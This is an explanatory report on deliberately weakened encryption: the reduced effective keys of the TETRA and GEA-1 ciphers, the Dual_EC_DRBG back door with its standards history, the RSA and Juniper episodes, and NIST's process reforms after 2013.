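| Cipher | Advertised key | Effective key | Reduction in keys to search | Introduced | Weakness explained publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 2²⁴ | 1998 | 2021 |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | 2⁴⁸ | 1995 | 2023 |
| TEA4 | 80 bits | 56 bits | 2²⁴ | 1995 | 2024 |
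| TEA7 | 192 bits | 56 bits | 2¹³⁶ | 2022 | 2024 |

TEA7's effective key is only as long as that of DES, although ETSI (2022) had presented the new algorithms as designed to secure TETRA networks "for at least the next 20 years". Unlike with TEA1, a buyer can now look this up, because ETSI has published both the cipher and its effective key length.

Open publication also let outsiders check a government's reassurance. Midnight Blue had noticed that a lookup table in TEA3 gives the same output for two different inputs, which is very unusual. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who told him that it was not a weakness but gave no details. Alich and colleagues then found that TEA3's 80-bit key register splits into two 40-bit parts and repeats far sooner than it should. They could not turn either finding into a practical attack. Their results so far are consistent with the British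 answer, though they call several design choices unnecessarily weak.

ETSI's decision did not cover end-to-end encryption, the extra layer it had recommended to TEA1 users. This encryption protects a message all the way from one radio to another. ETSI has never fully standardised it for TETRA, and suppliers sell their own versions. Midnight Blue examined one of these and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New TETRA Radio Encryption Flaws Expose Law Enforcement Communications* (2025).

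The team reported six new flaws in TETRA systems. The worst was an intentionally weakened variant of AES-128, a widely trusted cipher with a 128-bit key. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* gives the variant's effective key length as 56 bits, which leaves 2⁷² times fewer keys to search. Users of TETRA's end-to-end encryption include intelligence agencies and special forces. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers advise users to check whether they have the weakened variant.

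## The Dual_EC_DRBG back door

Anyone who obtained the specifications of GEA-1 or TEA1 could find the shortcut and use it. Dual_EC_DRBG (usually called Dual EC), a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST approved in 2006, has a weakness that fewer people could exploit. Cryptographers have explained it publicly since 2007, but an attacker also needs a secret number that only someone who chose the generator's constants could easily have known. If the NSA kept that number, the published standard contained a "nobody but us" back door.

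### What a random-number generator does

Encryption software constantly needs random numbers. Some become secret keys. Others, called *nonces*, are numbers the software sends unencrypted at the start of a connection and uses only once, so that no two connections are alike. A computer can collect only a little true randomness from unpredictable events in its hardware. It uses this randomness as a starting value, or seed, for a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed procedure that turns the seed into a long series of numbers.

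The generator holds an internal number called its *state*. At each step it calculates an output from the state, then replaces the state with a new one. The same state always leads to the same results, so anyone who learns the state can reproduce every later output. To prevent this, designers choose calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, so that an eavesdropper who sees an output cannot calculate the state from it.

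An eavesdropper who could work back from a public nonce to the generator's internal state could then run the generator forward and compute the same secret key as the victim's computer, without having to attack the cipher. As with TEA1, the attack works on recorded traffic.

### The algorithm and its secret number

Dual EC does its calculations on an *elliptic curve*, a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy a certain equation. A rule defines how to add two points to get a third. Adding *s* copies of a point Q together gives another point, written *s*Q. A computer can calculate *s*Q quickly even if *s* is 256 bits long, but there is no publicly known practical way to find *s* from Q and *s*Q.

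The standard fixes a curve and two points on it, P and Q. If the state is *s*, one step of the most common version is:

output = the *x*-coordinate of *s*Q, without its top 16 bits

next state = the *x*-coordinate of *s*P

The *x*-coordinate has 256 bits, so each step produces 240 bits, or 30 bytes, of output.

The curve's structure guarantees that P is some multiple of Q, so there is a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Outsiders cannot feasibly calculate *d*, but whoever creates the points can choose *d* first and derive one point from the other. Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, showed what that person could do. The output reveals almost all of the *x*-coordinate of *s*Q, and multiplying the point *s*Q by *d* gives:

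*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The *x*-coordinate of *s*P is the next state, and the attacker has found it without ever learning *s*.

A toy version with whole numbers works the same way, using powers in place of multiples and keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The designer picks Q = 5 and a secret *d* = 3, then publishes P = 10, the remainder of 5³ = 125. Suppose the victim's state is 7. The output is 17, the remainder of 5⁷, and the next state is 14, the remainder of 10⁷. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows *d* can calculate the remainder of 17³, which is also 14. With the victim's next state, the eavesdropper can work out the next output, 13 (the remainder of 5¹⁴), before the victim's computer produces it.

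With numbers this small, anyone could find *d* by trying powers of 5 until one left a remainder of 10, but the real curve is far too large for that search. The real attacker must also fill in the 16 missing bits of the output. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities, and about half do not match any point on the curve, which leaves roughly 2¹⁵ candidates. The attacker multiplies each by *d*, calculates the next output and compares it with what the victim's computer sent. Shumow and Ferguson tested this by replacing Q with a point of their own, for which they knew the secret number. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

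An honest designer could have produced the same kind of points and discarded *d*, or never known it. Whether the back door is usable therefore depends on what the designer knows, which no test of the generator's output can reveal.

### One design in three standards

X9, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) committee for financial industry standards, began work on random-number generation around 1998. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, joined the project in 2003. In his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, he recalls that the project made very little progress at first and eventually became mainly a US government effort. NIST and NSA staff did most of the work, with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency. X9's documents were not public, which made it hard to get comments from academics, so NIST began a parallel document with essentially the same text. NIST's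 version had four generators, two of which, including Dual EC, came from the NSA.

Meanwhile, an ISO subcommittee was well into drafting a standard on random numbers that did not include Dual EC. According to the reconstruction in *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), 19 of the 24 countries that voted in 2003 approved the draft. The United States was the only country to object to the whole document. It called the draft too shallow, said the unfinished ANSI text was much further developed, and attached a 153-page replacement based on that text. The replacement contained Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later approved. ISO published its standard with Dual EC in 2005, a year before NIST published its own.

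Openly offering a national draft to ISO was ordinary standards politics, but the NSA's authorship was much less visible. Several NSA employees took part in NIST's public workshop in July 2004, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC, and none of the workshop documents named a designer. NIST's final text listed two of its own staff, Kelsey and Elaine Barker, as the authors. Kelsey later cited it in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) as an example of a document that mentioned NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements. Bernstein and colleagues know of no document published at the time that pointed to the NSA as the source.

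Dual EC was far slower than the other generators, but there was a respectable argument for it. Johnson's slides justified the slowness with the promise of "increased assurance", because the generator's security was supposed to rest on one well-studied mathematical problem. That might appeal to a very cautious engineer who did not care about speed. NIST was in a poor position to judge this argument and was relying on the NSA, which had designed Dual EC, to review the design. In a note on an internal draft that made the same argument, Kelsey wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who really understood the attacks. In another note, he asked whether "one of the NSA guys" with the right mathematical background could check the text.

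### The objection about bias

A generator's output should be indistinguishable from fair coin tosses, but Dual EC's output is slightly biased. Only about half of all 256-bit numbers are *x*-coordinates of points on the curve. Dropping 16 bits from each *x*-coordinate reduces this bias but does not remove it, because some 240-bit outputs can come from a few more points than others and so appear slightly more often.

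Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, told NIST in a March 2006 paper that the generator was flawed. He thought the practical impact was modest, but he objected that a generator justified by its mathematical foundations should not have such a defect. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology improved his attack and concluded that the generator was insecure. Gjøsteen had missed the 1 February deadline for comments, but according to Bernstein and colleagues, NIST acted on other late comments. Kelsey now agrees that the bias violated NIST's own requirements.

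The obvious remedy was to drop more bits from each output, which would also have closed the back door. If the generator had dropped half of the 256 bits, an attacker who knew *d* would have had to try 2¹²⁸ possibilities instead of 2¹⁶. The critics who asked for this change didn't know its full value, because nobody had publicised the back door yet. NIST left the output as it was.

### The objection about P and Q

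Kelsey had raised the more serious question inside the project much earlier, when he emailed Johnson in October 2004 to ask where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the secret number that opens the back door. He added that one could instead generate Q by the method used for standard curve points, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". A public method of that sort, such as scrambling a published text into a point, would have let others check how Q was chosen and made it very hard for anyone to know *d*. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not recognized the significance at the time.

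In January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, filed a provisional patent application that described how to use Dual EC as a deliberate back door, for example to give law enforcement access, and how to choose the points so that no back door could exist. The US Patent Office referred the application to the Defense Department for a secrecy review that spring. Bernstein and colleagues conclude from this that the NSA knew of the back door by April 2005 at the latest. The department recommended against a secrecy order, and the full application went online in July 2006, but almost no one noticed it for seven years. Brown later said that he had tried to make the possibility public "at first quietly".

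According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson also reported the problem to the X9 committee in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way". It wanted existing devices that used these points to be eligible for government certification, and it said other users could reasonably generate their own. Kelsey recalls that the threat did not seem real to the committee. He says the obvious choice would have been to create new, verifiably random points and make them official, but at least one company had already built a product with the NSA's points.

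The compromise was an optional appendix that explained how to generate one's own points. Two other passages made it nearly useless. One recommended the official points "to avoid using potentially weak points", and another required them in any product that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for encryption products. The certification rule was already in a 2004 draft, so it may have been a leftover that nobody reconciled with the appendix. Even if it was, a company that replaced Q to protect its customers would have lost the certificate that was the main reason to include Dual EC. As far as Kelsey knew, no company ever generated verifiably random points.

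NIST approved the standard in June 2006 and revised it in March 2007. The revision concerned *additional input*, such as the time of day, which software could mix into the state before each request for random numbers. In the 2006 version, this mixing often defeated the back door. An attacker who saw one block of output could calculate *s*P, but the mixing changed *s* before the generator computed the next state, so *s*P no longer gave that state. The 2007 version updated the state again at the end of each request, before any mixing. The attacker could recover this updated state and then only had to guess the additional input.

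The change was officially meant to protect earlier random numbers if someone stole the generator's current state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have given this protection without restoring the back door. The choice is suspicious, but a committee can also pick a clumsy solution by accident.

### The warning of 2007

Shumow and Ferguson presented their attack in a short talk at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara in August 2007. They said in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately putting a back door in the generator and that they did not know how Q was chosen. They proposed dropping about half of the output bits or giving each copy of the generator its own random Q.

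Schneier recommended in *Wired* that November that nobody use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it was not withdrawing the algorithm because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'". NIST should not have required such evidence, because only the party that created the points could have supplied it, and that party had every reason to keep quiet if it knew *d*. NIST could have removed the doubt by replacing Q, whether or not the old Q was compromised.

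### How a discredited generator reached customers

Certification created a demand for Dual EC that had little to do with its quality. Project Bullrun's *Exploitability in TLS*, a web page by cryptographers who studied the generator, reports hundreds of certified implementations. By the end of 2007 academic cryptographers regarded Dual EC as dead. Even with every known optimisation it ran about a hundred times slower than the alternatives, so they wrongly assumed that nobody would use it.

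Most implementations of Dual EC were probably dormant. Microsoft and Cisco included it in their software but made other generators the default. OpenSSL, a free encryption library that millions of websites use, added it because a sponsor wanted the full set of NIST generators. Steve Marquess, an OpenSSL project manager, wrote in 2013 that he had not thought "anyone would be stupid enough to actually use it".

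RSA, one of the most influential companies in computer security, made Dual EC the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013), a Reuters article from December 2013, reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set Dual EC as the default, according to two people familiar with the contract. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as a secure technical advance.

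Two days after the report, RSA (2013) "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to use a generator it knew to be flawed, and said it had never intended to weaken its products. It said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had relied on NIST's judgment after the 2007 warning. In February 2014, the company's chairman, Art Coviello, added that its market had increasingly narrowed to the federal government and companies selling to it, and that having Dual EC as the default helped meet certification requirements.

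RSA's denial concerns what the company knew and intended, and leaves open whether the NSA paid for the default. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, thought RSA was probably telling the truth about its knowledge at the time of the contract, but found no good explanation for its conduct after 2007. Certification could justify keeping Dual EC as an option, but did not require RSA to make it the default, and Princeton CITP knew of no other major supplier that had done so. RSA's own date of 2004 is also a problem for the company, because NIST had not yet approved Dual EC then. On the available evidence, RSA more likely took a customer's money and stopped exercising its own judgement than knowingly took part in sabotage, but the result was the same for the people who relied on BSAFE.

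### What an attack would have cost

*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson et al., April 2014) showed that Dual EC could be exploited in practice. The researchers attacked four software libraries that use TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. They replaced the official points in each library with points for which they knew *d*, then measured how long a cluster of 16 processors needed to break a connection. Richard George, the former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, doubted that anyone could exploit Dual EC in practice. He said in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and show that they could recover the state "in real life", and that no one had done it, although Checkoway and colleagues had done so the month before.

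The work needed to exploit the back door depends on how much of the generator's output a server reveals. At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, two fewer than a full block. The attacker must therefore guess 32 bits of the *x*-coordinate instead of 16, which multiplies the work by 65,536. Many servers also send a random session number, which can make up for the missing bytes. The C version of BSAFE took both values from one continuous stretch of output, so attacks on its connections succeeded almost immediately.

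| Software | Was Dual EC the default? | Longest time to recover the state |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | 2.4 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, attacker sees a series of connections | No | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, attacker sees one connection | No | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, after the researchers fixed a bug | No | From about a second to 83 minutes or more |

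The range for OpenSSL reflects how much of the additional input the attacker can guess. The certified version of the library had a bug that stopped it from running at all with Dual EC switched on. A testing laboratory had approved it anyway, and no user seems to have complained, which suggests that hardly anyone had tried to use Dual EC with it.

These times would not be an obstacle for an intelligence agency, because the work divides easily among machines. About 1,000 processors would finish most of the attacks within a minute. For some kinds of server, an attacker who breaks the encryption on a single connection also learns the long-term key that proves the server's identity, and can then impersonate the server. The experiments show that someone with *d* could carry out these attacks, but not that anyone did, because the researchers had to use their own points.

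The attacker's main obstacle was the shortage of visible random bytes. *Extended Random*, a 2008 draft by Eric Rescorla and the NSA's Margaret Salter, would have removed it by letting both sides of a TLS connection send much longer public random values. The Defense Department requested and paid for the work, saying that the existing 28 bytes were too few for high-security use. But Bernstein and colleagues calculate that a server could make a billion billion connections with almost no chance of repeating a 28-byte value. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) offers two explanations: the NSA wrongly believed that the extension improved security, or it wanted to make Dual EC easier to exploit. The IETF never adopted the extension. RSA's BSAFE included it as an option, but RSA had switched it off in the version that Checkoway and colleagues tested.

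### What the 2013 disclosures prove

On 5 September 2013, *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and ProPublica published reports based on files from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The files described a programme, code-named Bullrun, to defeat the encryption in everyday use. *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, by Ball, Borger and colleagues, reported that the agency had circumvented or cracked much of the encryption that protects banking, medical records and email. A 2010 memo, quoted in The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016), described an "aggressive, multipronged effort to break widely used internet encryption technologies" over the previous decade.

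A related budget item, the SIGINT Enabling Project, cost about $250 million a year. Its stated methods included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial systems and influencing the standards those systems follow. This was the main news for cryptographers, who had suspected Dual EC for six years but had not known that it might be part of an organised effort against standards in general.

The link from the files to Dual EC is strong but indirect. The *Times* article did not name the generator, but it described a 2006 NIST standard with a "fatal weakness" that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007, and only Dual EC fits that description. It reported that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, and that the agency privately called this "a challenge in finesse". It said only that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered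 the weakness.

Several facts no longer depend on the newspaper reports. NIST's own staff confirm that the NSA designed Dual EC and supplied P and Q. According to the 2004 email, the agency rejected a safer way to generate Q and stopped Johnson from discussing it in public. The mathematics of the back door is beyond dispute. The claim that the NSA kept *d* is still an inference, and there appears to be no public record of the agency using *d* to read anyone's messages.

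George has given the fullest innocent explanation. He said that the NSA wanted the generator for its own use, and that he had told the people writing the standard that nobody else would choose it because "it looks ugly, it's really slow". He said others were welcome to use different points. This account fits the agency's concern in 2005 for existing devices. It does not explain why the NSA forbade Johnson to mention a safer Q, or why it would pay RSA to distribute such a generator to thousands of outside users. If the agency had derived Q from a harmless starting value, it could have published that value and largely ended the argument.

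Dual EC is therefore the strongest case of suspected sabotage of a public standard, and most cryptographers treat it as proven, although no known document or official finding states the purpose outright. NIST acted without waiting for such proof. Within days it "strongly" advised against using the generator, as Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported, and it later removed Dual EC from the standard.

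### Juniper and the failure of "nobody but us"

The argument for a back door like this one is that foreign spies cannot use it without *d*. As far as anyone knows, no outsider has calculated *d*. But an intruder at Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, got around this by replacing Q.

Juniper's NetScreen devices create virtual private networks, encrypted links that companies and agencies use to connect their offices. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the history from dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the devices' operating system. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC, using its own Q instead of the NSA's. Juniper could do this without losing certification because the certificate covered a second, older generator called X9.31. Juniper later said that Dual EC only supplied starting values for X9.31, whose output would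 hide Dual EC's raw numbers from an attacker.

In fact the second generator, X9.31, never ran in the default configuration. It was supposed to run in a loop that stopped once a counter passed 31, but the Dual EC code used the same counter and left it at 32. The loop was therefore skipped, and the device sent out the raw output of Dual EC. The same release lengthened the device's public nonces from 20 bytes to 32, which was ideal for an attacker, who needs at least about 26 bytes to recover the generator's state. The accredited laboratory that certified ScreenOS did not notice that the certified generator was not running.

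From 2008, anyone who knew the secret number for Juniper's Q could have decrypted at least some of its customers' traffic. Juniper has never explained how it generated that Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone did. By August 2012, someone had broken into the company's systems and changed Q in the source code, along with the expected answer in a self-test. The attack required almost no other changes, and devices with the new Q produced numbers that looked just as random as before. Juniper shipped the altered code to customers for more than three years.

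Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code during a review. Outside researchers began reverse-engineering the software at once. According to ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), one of them noticed the next day that an error message beside the altered number referred to an elliptic-curve generator, and they soon connected it to Dual EC. Checkoway and colleagues later bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew *d*, and decrypted test connections using only each connection's recorded traffic.

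The US government has never publicly identified the intruder. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to attribution without conclusive evidence. Bloomberg also reported that Juniper had used Dual EC because the Defense Department made certain future contracts depend on it, according to a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees. Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected back door, and some were uneasy, but NIST had approved the generator and the Defense Department was a large customer.

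The Pentagon's demand is equally consistent with George's claim that the government wanted Dual EC for itself and with a plan to spread a back door through exported equipment. Either way, the United States made its own side vulnerable, because NetScreen's customers included the Defense Department, major banks and nine of the world's ten largest telecommunications companies.

Juniper's lawyer told Congress in 2020 that the use of Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who worked on the analysis, replied in CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* that this was technically true of the break-in but missed the point, since the intruders used their access to alter the generator. Without Dual EC, they would have had to build a back door from scratch, making large code changes that a reviewer might have spotted. Because Dual EC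 was already there, they only had to substitute their own key. The "nobody but us" argument does not hold if a rival can do this.

Juniper's first repair in December 2015 restored its old Q, and the company removed Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings. In 2018, the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report about the affair. It has since said it cannot find the document.

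## How NIST reformed its process after 2013

NIST dropped Dual EC within months of the Snowden disclosures but took until 2016 to finish rewriting the process it had used to approve the generator. An outside review attributed the failure largely to ordinary weaknesses at NIST, such as a shortage of cryptographers and careless record-keeping, which had left the agency dependent on the NSA.

### From the first warning to the new rules

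On 10 September 2013, five days after the first press reports, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC and reopened its random-number standards for public comment. That November it began a review of how it develops cryptographic standards. In February 2014 it published a draft description of the process, NISTIR 7977. NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, also asked the agency's main outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to investigate.

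In April 2014 NIST issued a draft standard without Dual EC and told users to switch to one of the three remaining generators as quickly as possible. The final revision followed in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

VCAT reported in July 2014, and NIST said it would complete NISTIR 7977 by the end of that year. Instead, it published a second draft and a reply to the committee in early 2015, and the final document in 2016.

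### What the outside experts found

VCAT relied on seven experts. They included Ron Rivest of MIT, who co-invented the RSA cipher, Edward Felten of Princeton, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, and Steve Lipner, who worked on software security at Microsoft. Federal law on advisory committees did not allow them to write a joint report, so each wrote a separate one, and NIST published all seven.

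The review was quick and depended heavily on NIST's own account. The experts held two conference calls and one full-day meeting, and the first reports arrived eight days later. Nobody from the NSA attended, and the agency was still vetting its correspondence with NIST for release. Preneel, who had not seen the original documents, concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he could not tell whether it had been complicit or whether the NSA had pressured its staff. Vint Cerf of Google thought NIST's staff were probably too hard on themselves.

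Felten's main finding was that NIST had deferred to the NSA when it should have used its own judgement. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) reports that NIST employed only four cryptographers at the time and had no expert on elliptic curves. The cryptographers concentrated on the generators they understood and left Dual EC largely to the NSA. When outside researchers reported the bias in Dual EC's output, the NSA said no fix was needed, and NIST accepted this.

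A NIST staff member told the experts that the agency had asked about the back door, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" It should instead have asked whether a standard ought to include an algorithm that could have one.

The financial standards committee, X9, made matters worse. Felten pointed out that such committees work by compromise and will often accept a proposal that seems harmless if one member is determined to have it. NIST then adopted much of X9's text without thoroughly rechecking it. Kelsey gave a similar account from inside NIST in 2015, saying that Dual EC had a champion on the editing committee and that the committee ignored or played down outside criticism.

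Poor records made the warnings easier to overlook. Authors handled public comments however they liked, and Kelsey found that old drafts, minutes and internal analyses were often hard to locate. Lipner wrote that there was no clear record that NIST had considered the objections and resolved them. He suggested tracking comments as large software projects track bugs, so that managers could see which were unresolved before approving a standard. Preneel also could not rule out improper pressure without a full record of who had decided what.

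### The agreement with the NSA

The NSA's influence also had a formal basis. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for civilian government standards and directed it to draw on the NSA's technical advice. Kostyuk and Landau explain that a 1989 agreement between the agencies gave the NSA more control than the Act appears to have intended. The agreement created a working group, with three members from each agency, to review NIST's planned security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go to the President. NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved, so the NSA could delay a standard by objecting.

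NSA representatives overrode NIST's representatives in several disputes during the 1990s. One concerned the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher and let the government hold copies of users' keys. NIST received 320 public comments on the proposal, two of them supportive, and approved it as a federal standard anyway in 1994. Cryptographers blamed NIST because they did not know its staff had objected.

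The 1989 agreement was still in force when NIST approved Dual EC in 2006, although none of the seven experts reported that the NSA had invoked it. A new agreement replaced it in 2010. Felten thought the new text fitted the law better, but it still required the joint working group to review NIST's security techniques before publication for consistency with national security.

VCAT accepted that NIST would keep talking to the NSA, but recommended that NIST be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted", either with its own staff or with help from outside cryptographers. It also asked NIST's senior managers to review the required contacts with the NSA and to request changes to any that made it harder to develop the best standards.

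### What NIST changed

The table lists the main recommendations and what NIST did about them. It draws on NIST's February 2015 reply, which addressed many of them, and on the accounts by Kelsey and by Kostyuk and Landau.

| What the reviewers wanted | What NIST did |
|---|---|
| Openness about comments | Promised to disclose all comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbids it |
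| Better records | Planned a formal system for keeping drafts, notes and internal analyses |
| More cryptographers | Put an extra $6 million into cryptographic work in 2015, and more than tripled the number of cryptographers by 2019 |
| Freedom to reject NSA advice | Stated that its mission was strong cryptography, and that it needed enough expertise to decide independently |
| Clear attribution | Required NSA co-authors to appear as authors, and promised to identify the agency's contributions |
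| More open competitions | Said it intended to use them where experts had not agreed on the best approach |
| A way to challenge decisions | Planned an appeals procedure, limited to whether NIST had followed its own process |
| A clearer agreement with the NSA | Promised a revised version |
| A review of the legal duty to consult the NSA | Left the duty in place, since only Congress could remove it |

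Several of these changes address what went wrong with Dual EC. The standard would now have to name the NSA as the generator's designer, and NIST would have to answer publicly when a cryptographer reported a bias or asked where the constants came from. NIST now considers NSA-designed algorithms only after public review and analysis.

Kelsey nevertheless thought that the new procedures "might help, but mostly they're not enough" to prevent another Dual EC. He put more weight on independent expertise and on changing NIST's working culture and its relationship with the NSA. He also wanted NIST to recognise that well-funded attackers now target cryptographic standards, possibly through insiders. Standards bodies were used to companies trying to get their patents into a standard, but had less experience of people trying to weaken one. Kelsey's caution seems right, because recording the NSA's advice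 does not help much if nobody at NIST can tell whether it is sound.

By that measure the growth in staff, from four to somewhat more than twelve, was probably the most important reform. It still left NIST dependent on outsiders for much of its analysis, and it fell well short of Rivest's suggestion of at least two cryptographers for every standard, or about 40 to begin with. NIST also hosts five or six guest researchers in cryptography each year, some sponsored by foreign governments. They add expertise, and foreign governments may find it easier to trust an agency that lets their own researchers work inside it.

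### What NIST left undone

Rivest made a more radical proposal about existing standards. He wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether any of them would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the NSA knew. If the NSA refused to answer, NIST should treat every standard with significant NSA input as tainted and schedule it for replacement, unless it had a security proof that outside cryptographers accepted. NIST did not take this up in its 2015 reply. The request might have achieved little, since a dishonest agency could give a reassuring answer, but the rule about tainted standards would have worked without the NSA's cooperation.

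Rivest also wanted all communication between NIST and the NSA about standards to be in writing and on the public record. Kostyuk and Landau report that NIST now accepts submissions on proposed standards only in writing. This is narrower than Rivest's proposal, because the agencies' technical staff still hold their monthly meetings. Daniel Bernstein, one of NIST's most persistent critics, did not trust that the agencies had no back channel.

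The experts disagreed about NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA. Preneel thought NIST should ideally be free of it, and Representative Alan Grayson had offered an amendment to remove it, but it is still law. Lipner and Felten both wanted NIST to keep using the NSA's knowledge. Felten cited the stronger S-boxes in DES and the NSA's correction to a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of a file. Keeping the duty is defensible because NIST does not have to follow the NSA's advice. The unfinished revision of the agreement between the agencies is a bigger gap. NIST promised in 2015 to develop a new version, but there appears to be no public record that the agencies ever signed one.

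NIST could withdraw the Dual EC generator without much disruption because the same standard already included three alternatives. Rivest therefore recommended that NIST approve at least two methods for every purpose, based on different mathematical assumptions so that one attack would be unlikely to break both. In its reply, NIST discussed patents and royalties but did not commit to providing alternatives.

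NIST dealt with only part of the concern about its recommended elliptic curves. The NSA had supplied 15 of them for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It generated most of them by running starting numbers, called seeds, through a public one-way function. Anyone can check that a seed produces its curve, but the NSA has not explained how it picked the seeds.

Felten described how this could hide a weakness. If one curve in a million had a flaw that only the NSA knew about, the agency could try seeds until one produced a flawed curve, which would take a million attempts on average, and then hand over that seed as if it were random. This works only if there is a class of weak curves that outsiders have not discovered and that is large enough to find by trial and error. NIST's staff told the experts that researchers knew of no such class, and Preneel wrote that most experts believed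 the curves had no back door. The evidence for sabotage is therefore much weaker than for Dual EC.

Felten recommended that NIST generate new curves in public, from demonstrably random seeds. NIST asked for comments and planned a workshop for June 2015. In 2023 it approved additional curves that independent researchers designed, and kept the most widely used NSA curves. Users can now avoid the NSA's curves and still follow NIST's recommendations, but NIST did not hold the public selection that Felten proposed.

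### The proposal to split the NSA

The reforms at NIST could not change the NSA's own incentives. The Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, five advisers appointed by President Obama, tried to change them in its December 2013 report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*. It recommended that the US government "fully support and not undermine efforts to create encryption standards". It also recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department, and having different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force.

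The White House rejected the change of leadership before it published the report. Obama's surveillance reforms of January 2014 included neither the pledge on encryption standards nor the separate defensive agency. In June 2014, Ellen Richey of Visa, another of VCAT's experts, wrote that she understood the NSA might be considering some separation of duties. The NSA instead merged its spying and defensive directorates in 2016. In 2019 it set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate within the agency.

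A separate defensive agency would have given NIST an adviser with no stake in weak ciphers. But good defensive advice often comes from people who know the latest attacks, as with the S-boxes in DES, and codebreakers would have had less reason to share that knowledge with a separate agency. Because the government kept codebreaking and defense in one agency, NIST's own rules and staff remain its main protection.

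### Why NIST kept its international standing

Surprisingly, foreign cryptographers kept working with NIST. Kostyuk and Landau give two reasons: NIST responded quickly and openly, and no other organisation could take its place.

Part of the goodwill dated from the late 1990s, when NIST held an open competition to replace DES. It consulted the public on the criteria, let cryptographers attack one another's entries, and published its reasons after each round. Only one of the 15 full submissions came from a wholly American team, and a Belgian design won and became AES. NIST had worried that the NSA might report a classified weakness in an entry, because it could not have explained why it was rejecting the cipher, but this never happened. So NIST had a better way of choosing algorithms several years before it approved Dual EC, and many cryptographers saw that approval as a lapse by an agency they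 knew.

The best evidence that NIST recovered is that people kept taking part in its work. When it began looking for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. Preneel, who had criticized NIST in 2014, told Kostyuk and Landau in 2019 that it was "doing a good job" in a difficult situation.

However, taking part does not necessarily show trust. A senior cryptographer from Asia told Kostyuk and Landau that if NIST chose an algorithm, people all over the world would use it. That is a good reason to enter, even for someone wary of NIST. Kostyuk and Landau acknowledge that not everyone at NIST's first workshop on the subject trusted the agency. Several of their interviewees also had long-standing ties to NIST, and Landau herself had served on one of its advisory boards. These people know the agency well but may be more inclined to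 forgive it than a foreign government would be.

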